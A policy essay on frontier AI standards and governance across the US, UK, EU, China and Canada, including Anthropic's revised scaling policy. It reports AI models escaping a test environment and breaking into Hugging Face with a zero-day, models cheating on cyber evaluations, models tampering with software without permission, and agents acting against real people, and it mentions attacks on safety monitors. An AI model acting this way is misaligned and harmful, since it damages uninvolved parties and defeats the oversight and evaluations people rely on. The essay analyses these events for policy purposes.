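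The voting rules add to the pressure for vague wording. To pass the main ballot, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's full members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 36 full members vote and nine oppose the draft, it passes with 75% in favour. If ten oppose it, it fails, even with 72% in favour. Drafters therefore have a reason to soften any requirement that might lose them the last few votes they need.

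American national standards go through similar steps, but organisations rather than countries vote on them. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, accredits the groups that write them. These groups must follow the usual rules for consensus standards on openness, objections and appeals, and must balance the interests on each committee. For safety standards, ANSI's usual test is that no category of member, such as producers or users, has more than a third of the seats. This test is harder to apply to frontier AI than to products such as boilers, because some companies fit more than one category. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, invest in other developers and sell access to those developers' models, so each could count as a producer or a user. If a committee classed them as users, developers could hold more of its seats than the rule seems to allow.

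### Two ISO/IEC standards for any organisation

SC 42 has published two standards on managing AI risk. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894 from February 2023, takes the general steps of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI, for example on the risks of poor training data. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — guidance on risk management* lists it at stage 60.60, ISO's code for a published standard. The standard contains only guidance, so a company can't breach it.

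ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier can then examine the organisation and issue a certificate.

SC 42 wrote both standards for a wide range of organizations. ANSI's catalogue describes the guidance in 23894 as suitable for "any organization and its context". A hospital that uses AI to sort X-rays can follow the same text as OpenAI. Neither standard sets capability thresholds, explains how to test whether a model helps novices make weapons, or specifies how well a developer must protect model weights. Such provisions were also unlikely because the committee had largely settled the text of 23894 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

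Frontier developers can still benefit from ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires internal audits, which most of their own frameworks don't mention. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the certificate couldn't resolve the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, because the standard doesn't address how dangerous a jailbreak has to be before a company must withdraw a model.

### INCITS 594202x

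An American project aims to fill this gap. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, is running it as project INCITS 594202x. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write the standard, called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The invitation was published on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, though a project like this takes much longer than that to arrange.

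The standard is to cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and every stage of risk management. ANSI gives cyberattacks and biological threats as examples of the risks. The word "unique" suggests that the committee will leave to other standards the problems that ordinary AI also causes, such as biased hiring. Loss of control and automated AI research seem to fall within the scope, but nobody has a good test for either, so the committee will have to decide how much it can usefully require.

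The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would keep risk management in step with the technology. The forum's members are more likely to follow a standard they helped write, but they could also use the committee to turn their existing practices, including the vague parts, into a national standard. People from outside the industry could prevent this if enough of them join the committee and stay for the whole process. Speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley were scheduled to speak at a session on the project at ANSI's July conference.

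The project was at an early stage in June, when INCITS was still looking for contributors. The "202x" in its name is a placeholder for the year of publication. If the standard takes two to three years from June, it will appear between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Large developers covered by California's SB 53 would then have to address it in their frameworks.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain has mostly tried to get companies to agree to good practice without passing a law. Its biggest success was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it announced with South Korea at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, and again before release. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. They promised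 not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

That last promise is stronger than anything the US federal government has required. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no one is assigned to decide whether it has crossed one. The companies also commit to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks, but the commitments don't give those outsiders any power.

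Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. METR counts 16 original signatories and four that joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. The government had no penalty for the other eight.

### AISI's programme for best practice

On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it plans to contribute by working with developers and other governments on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. Starting from practices that AISI had already tried out might save a standards committee a good part of the drafting time.

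AISI focuses on development because it thinks risks emerge earlier than they used to. A test just before release comes too late if the model has already had access to computers and the internet inside the company for weeks. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

Results that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2026 show fairly clearly which practices need work. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute's researchers found cheating in all of their cyber evaluations. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people rely on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI also attacked the monitors that companies use to watch their models and reported problems that remain unresolved. After its agents took unsanctioned action against real people during a test, AISI tightened the security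 of its test environments, and said in October that it had more to do.

AISI also found that giving agents more computing power during tests changed both what they could do and how fast AI seemed to be improving. An agreed practice could require developers to report results under several limits on computing power.

AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and it has no power to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. This goodwill has allowed AISI to find dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but a company that feared AISI was preparing binding rules might stop sending it models.

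The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons argued in November that cooperation of this kind doesn't guarantee access before release, reports of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The lack of guaranteed action matters most for standards, because AISI could show that a developer had ignored an agreed practice on isolating tests and the developer could carry on as before.

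### The frontier AI bill that never came

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After the party won the election, the government said in the King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. It then repeatedly put off the bill.

By October 2026 ministers were arguing that an AI bill wasn't needed. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. Narayan argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. The minister therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer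 that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids it to train a model. Copyright law also doesn't stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States and selling it in Britain.

The Commons committee wanted legislation. Its report of 18 November listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. It suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks and an international convention.

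The government chose to seek international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for it:

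1. People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. These will have to be much more specific than the four aims for anyone to check compliance.

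On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected any domestic frontier AI law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and thought that legally requiring independent tests before release would be counterproductive. Officials also worried that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

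Experience in the EU gives Byrne's position some support, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models there despite the AI Act. Britain is a smaller market, so companies would lose less by leaving it, but a modest law on reporting incidents would hardly be reason enough to leave. The officials' worry about AISI is more convincing. Companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, and they could stop doing so while continuing to sell finished models to British customers.

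The government may also be less opposed to legal powers than Reynolds suggested. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith says the clause gives the government very broad discretion. Without published criteria for using that discretion, ministers could issue ad hoc orders like the Commerce Department's.

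### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for developing AI. King Charles had invited people from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland that September to discuss whether they could agree on shared principles. The discussions that followed were confidential, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that hosts policy conferences, drafted the principles.

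LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, quotes a promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Companies could agree on this in about three months partly because few people would object to it, but it is too vague for an auditor to use to fail a company. A standard for keeping humans in control would have to specify, for example, which actions an AI agent may take without asking, how quickly a person must be able to stop it, and how to test both.

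The foundation doesn't intend the principles to prescribe a regulatory system (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026), so it would be unfair to criticise them for not doing so. The Joint Commitment that companies signed at the White House in September is also vague, but it now has deadlines. LaCasse reports that the White House task force expects companies to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December, and to have their controls and review committees ready by 31 January 2027. It isn't clear what happens to a company that misses these deadlines.

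### China's framework and national standards

China links standards much more closely to permission to operate. Its main committee for AI safety standards is TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity, which brings together officials, companies and researchers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has a leading role in it.

TC260 published the national AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework sorts risks by source, such as flaws in a model or the way people use it, and pairs them with technical and organisational measures. The risks range from biased data to AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second version puts more emphasis on loss of control and on models with public weights. It also proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, what people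 use it for and how widely they use it. The framework is guidance for later rules and standards, so companies face no penalty under it.

TC260's more detailed standards have more practical force. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have needed to assess its security and register it with the authorities if it could influence public opinion. In 2024 TC260 issued a technical document on how to do the assessment. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that ignores it will have trouble registering its product.

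This standard sets numerical performance requirements, which Western governments have not managed to do for frontier models. It limits both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. But most of the 31 risks concern what a model says, such as content that threatens state power or discriminates against a group. A 95% refusal rate would also be weak protection against people trying to build a weapon, since about 40% of them would get an answer within ten independent tries.

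### The Shanghai framework

The government-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is the Chinese document closest to a Western company's safety framework, and it covers the whole risk management cycle.

Each danger has two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and closer control over who can use it. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and the developer of a model that crosses it must stop developing or releasing the model until the risk is reduced. The laboratory tested leading models of the time against these thresholds, and none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and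 chemical weapons.

These results were useful because one organisation applied the same lines to models from several companies, which isn't possible with developers' own frameworks. But the framework is voluntary, and no regulator enforces its red lines. Its clearest influence on a company so far is the 2026 framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI produced with Z.AI.

Other Chinese developers have made less specific promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their safety work, but did not promise to set thresholds at which they would stop.

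### Canada's lapsed law

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of high-impact to later regulations. Critics complained that the government was asking Parliament to approve a law without knowing whom it covered. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. The bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would not bring the act back wholesale.

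Two pieces of standards work connected with the act continued after the bill expired. One is a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the government published in September 2023 to cover the period until the act took effect. Companies that signed it, including the Canadian developer Cohere, promised to assess risks, test their systems for weaknesses and monitor them after release. The code remains in place, but no law is set to follow it.

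The Standards Council of Canada had its own programme, funded with C$8.6 million over five years from the 2021 federal budget. The programme brings companies, officials and researchers together to work out which AI standards the country needs, and Canadian experts help write international standards through SC 42. This work could continue because its funding and authority did not depend on the act. Canadian companies can still follow the resulting standards, but the act would have given them a much stronger reason to do so by making risk management a legal duty.

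## Why some standards efforts continued and others were dropped

Canada's AI standards programme kept its funding and continued after the country's AI bill lapsed. Elsewhere, too, some efforts have survived setbacks that ended others. The usual explanations are the law, the government in power, public scandal, competition, money, the speed of AI development and lobbying. Each explanation fits only some cases.

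### Four outcomes

An effort has continued if its main requirements and aims are intact. It has continued under another name or aim if the organisation survives but officials have changed its title and purpose. It is weaker if developers are now expected to do less, or to do it later. The table lists it as "dropped" if nobody follows it or works on it any more.

| Effort | Legal basis | Outcome | Date |
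|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Act of Congress | Continued | Since January 2023 |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Dropped | January 2025 |
| NIST's draft on misuse (AI 800-1) | Executive order | Weakened: no final text by the end of 2025 | 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | None in statute | Continued under another name and aim | June 2025, September 2026 |
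| UK AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | None in statute | Continued under another name and aim | February 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | Company promises | Continued: 12 of 20 frameworks published | December 2025 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Company promise | Weakened | February 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Bill | Dropped, though SB 53 kept parts of it | September 2024 |
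| EU rules for high-risk AI | EU law | Weakened by delay | June 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | EU law | Continued | Since July 2025 |
| UK frontier AI bill | Manifesto promise | Dropped | December 2026 |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill | Dropped | January 2025 |

Survival is a poor measure of value. An effort can last because it asks for so little that nobody bothers to end it.

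### Legal basis

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. He couldn't do the same to NIST's framework, because the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed NIST to write one. This comparison is more informative than most because the same president faced both documents in the same year, but he also had less reason to oppose a voluntary framework than an order that required companies to report to the government.

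State AI laws impose binding duties, and the Trump administration has tried to get rid of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Republicans later failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The order could not cancel state laws itself, because a president needs a court or Congress to override them.

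In June 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a more generous proposal, apparently a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, it would add federal provisions on the safety of frontier models and on AI's effects on jobs, and would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December, and California's SB 53 remained in force.

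Statutes can be changed, but more slowly than executive orders. EU legislators took about seven months of negotiation and votes to postpone their rules for high-risk AI, while Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with one signature.

An effort can also survive without a statute, as the American and British safety institutes have. Each government found a use for its institute in national security and changed its name and purpose to match. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the American institute, CAISI, into law, which would make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to close it. The bill would also have renamed it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but Trump gave it a different new name three months after the vote.

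### Changes of government

The change of president adequately explains the end of Executive Order 14110, but a change of government doesn't explain why Britain and Canada dropped their AI bills. In Britain, Labour promised a frontier AI bill, won the election and then abandoned the bill while still in power. Canada's Liberals stayed in office after their bill lapsed and chose not to reintroduce it.

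Trump's policy changed considerably within one term. In January 2025 he ended the reporting requirement for frontier models, and by June 2026 he was asking companies to show the government their strongest models before release. Changes in what models could do probably mattered more here than who was president.

AI was a major issue in the November 2026 midterms, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that regulating it would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Democrats will control the agenda from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

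### Competition and Anthropic's pause commitment

The clearest evidence that competition weakens standards comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's "if-then" commitments, if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place. If they weren't ready in time, the company had to pause.

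Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took the promise as unconditional. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

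Anthropic's policy always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

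Anthropic had also adjusted individual requirements. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third safety level, it dropped the requirement that its security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It argued that an attacker was more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than by stealing the model. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

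On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available.
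- The federal government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and had done little about safety.
- Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

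Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It now lists stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to delay a model only in certain situations. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
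| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost than the competitor's | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If a rival is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards, none of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but a firm promise would matter most to the public, and hurt the company most, in this situation. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

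Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also value Anthropic's addition of a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk. But they worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to promise less.

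Other companies had qualified their commitments before that. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained a clause that lets the company weaken its safeguards after a rival's riskier release, as long as it stays more protective than the rival. Anterola and colleagues quote no such clause from Google DeepMind's framework, but they note the company's statement that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers take similar ones.

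If two companies have clauses like OpenAI's, each has to stay stricter than the other to use them, so the clauses alone can't reduce both companies' safeguards to nothing. The danger is that a third company promises very little, and each careful developer then weakens its safeguards towards that company's level in small steps that each pass the developer's own test.

Competition explains less of what companies actually do. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Johnson describes the same announcement as a delay in release. Both could be correct, because Dario Amodei wrote that the company had also held back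 the general release of new models until it improved its filters against misuse. He wrote that it had limited its own staff's use of another model as well.

Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% that morning. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the rise gives companies some reason to doubt that the market will punish any delay.

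The delay leaves outsiders with little to rely on, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version was still current, so none of this was in the written commitment. Anthropic is also one of the leaders, and a leader can wait six weeks more easily than a company trying to catch up.

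### Competition with China

Fear of falling behind China has similarly shaped American policy. In its budget request for 2027, NIST justifies more money for CAISI partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Trump also defended his order opposing state laws as a way to win a race.

China complicates this argument because it is in the same race and has stricter rules. Its chatbot rules mostly concern output, so they may not slow research much, but they show that a country can compete and regulate at once. The US and Chinese governments have also found an area of agreement. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

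### The Hugging Face breach

Many people expected a serious accident to win the support for standards that years of argument had not. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs the leading online library of AI models and data. They had exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in another company's product, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

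Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the AI was its own. Hugging Face found that the hacking took place on 9–13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

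In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The first sign came weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. A standard that required developers to investigate every such escape before running another test might have prevented the breach.

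The day after OpenAI's announcement, Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported renewed calls for regulation. By the end of the month, the committee's Democrats had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) had called for an investigation and legally binding standards. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI to release its logs and say, by 24 August, when it learned of the attack and when it stopped the agents. The Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't compel an answer.

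Ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. Its promise to keep models from hacking into systems on their own was probably a response to the summer's incidents. The breach also led to the European Commission's first major inquiry under the AI Act. But Congress passed no law on frontier AI, and British ministers rejected one in December, though they knew what had happened.

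The timing also shows that the breach did not cause everything that followed it. Trump signed his order on pre-release testing in early June, five weeks before the hacking began. The breach seems to have sped up work already under way and drawn particular attention to the danger of models escaping during tests. Companies and governments mostly responded with promises and letters, which were the quickest tools to use. The American chemical industry similarly responded to the Bhopal disaster with a voluntary code.

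### Staff and money

NIST, which writes most of the federal guidance on AI, has had an unstable few years. By May 2025 it had about 420 fewer employees, mostly because of schemes that encouraged people to leave, according to Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*. The White House then asked Congress to cut its budget to $832 million. Congress refused. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the later figures, in millions of dollars:

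| | 2025 | 2026 | White House request for 2027 | House proposal for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |
| Without projects that members of Congress added | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 |
| NIST's laboratories | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |

NIST's total budget seems to have grown by 60% in 2026, but nearly all the growth went to projects that individual members of Congress had picked. Excluding those projects, the budget rose by about 2% and the laboratories' share fell slightly.

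CAISI receives about $10 million a year, a tiny part of this. The White House wants to raise that to $28 million in 2027 while cutting funding for the rest of the laboratories. The bill to put CAISI into law would authorise only $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

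Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money. DSIT, the government department that runs it, lists £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2030. The institute's budget will therefore fall slightly, and further after inflation, but it can plan four years ahead.

The American centre also has trouble keeping a leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST still published its draft on measuring uplift that November, so work on methods continued.

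Officials also asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre will gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, and interference with the findings would be more serious if the centre had more influence and money.

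Funding affects how much an institute can do, but it is a weaker explanation of which efforts last. CAISI has survived two name changes on a budget that a frontier developer could spend in about a day. Britain's institute is well funded but has not led to a law, and ministers cited its good relations with companies as a reason not to pass one. Budgets also partly reflect political support. The White House wants to more than double CAISI's budget because it has found work it wants the centre to do, such as testing Chinese models.

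### The pace of AI

Documents that set exact numbers for frontier models tend to go out of date first. Anthropic's original policy had several, including a rule on how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced most of them with general requirements in October 2024. It also doubled the longest permitted gap between full assessments from three months to six, because its teams had been putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. By July 2026 the policy was on its ninth version, the fifth that year.

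NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, contains almost nothing that a new model could make obsolete. It advises organisations to measure risk but leaves the method to them. This helps explain why the framework has lasted, and also why a developer can follow it without changing a model release.

China's standard for chatbots does have exact numbers, and it has lasted since 2024. It measures how often a model refuses banned questions, and the government can keep asking the same kinds of question as models improve. Rapid AI progress therefore seems to cause the most trouble for standards that depend on what the newest models can do, which are the standards most needed for frontier AI.

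### Industry support and lobbying

Companies have often succeeded in making rules milder. Pillsbury reports that the White House edited its June 2026 order to meet industry concerns, and that earlier drafts had allowed up to 90 days for government review, compared with 30 in the final version. When California's legislators wrote SB 53, they also dropped the parts of SB 1047 that the industry most disliked.

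The industry has been much less successful at getting what it wants from Congress. Several large developers have supported a single federal law to replace state ones, but Congress has not passed one despite repeated attempts. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but by November the centre still had $10 million and no permanent director.

Industry opposition may be a serious threat to a new rule, and industry support only weak protection, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. One veto or a few nervous legislators can stop or soften a bill, whereas passing it takes majorities in both houses and a president's signature. Lobbyists who are good at stopping or softening bills aren't necessarily good at getting them passed.

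### How far the cases can separate causes

Legal basis is the best-supported explanation for why some efforts continued, because state laws and NIST's framework both outlasted a hostile or indifferent administration that revoked an executive order in a day. The cases also give fair support to two other explanations, that industry opposition weakens rules and that fast progress in AI gradually makes the most specific documents outdated. Competition explains well why companies make conditional promises, but it explains less well why they delay a model. Changes of government and public incidents seem to affect the timing more than the result, and funding mostly affects how much work gets done.

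This comparison doesn't prove which factors mattered, because seven factors that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only twelve cases. Several factors also changed together. In January 2025 the United States got a new president who disliked his predecessor's executive order, had support from much of the technology industry, and wanted to beat China. Any one of these might have been enough to end the reporting duty.

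The cases aren't independent, either. California's legislators drew on company frameworks when they wrote SB 53, and Anthropic cited the federal government's lack of interest in safety when it weakened its framework. A failure in one place can therefore cause a failure in another, so a single cause can look like two.

The bill on CAISI could provide a cleaner comparison. If Congress passes it, the centre will keep its work and staff but gain a basis in statute. People could then see whether the statute makes it harder for the next Commerce Secretary to rename, redirect or silence the centre.
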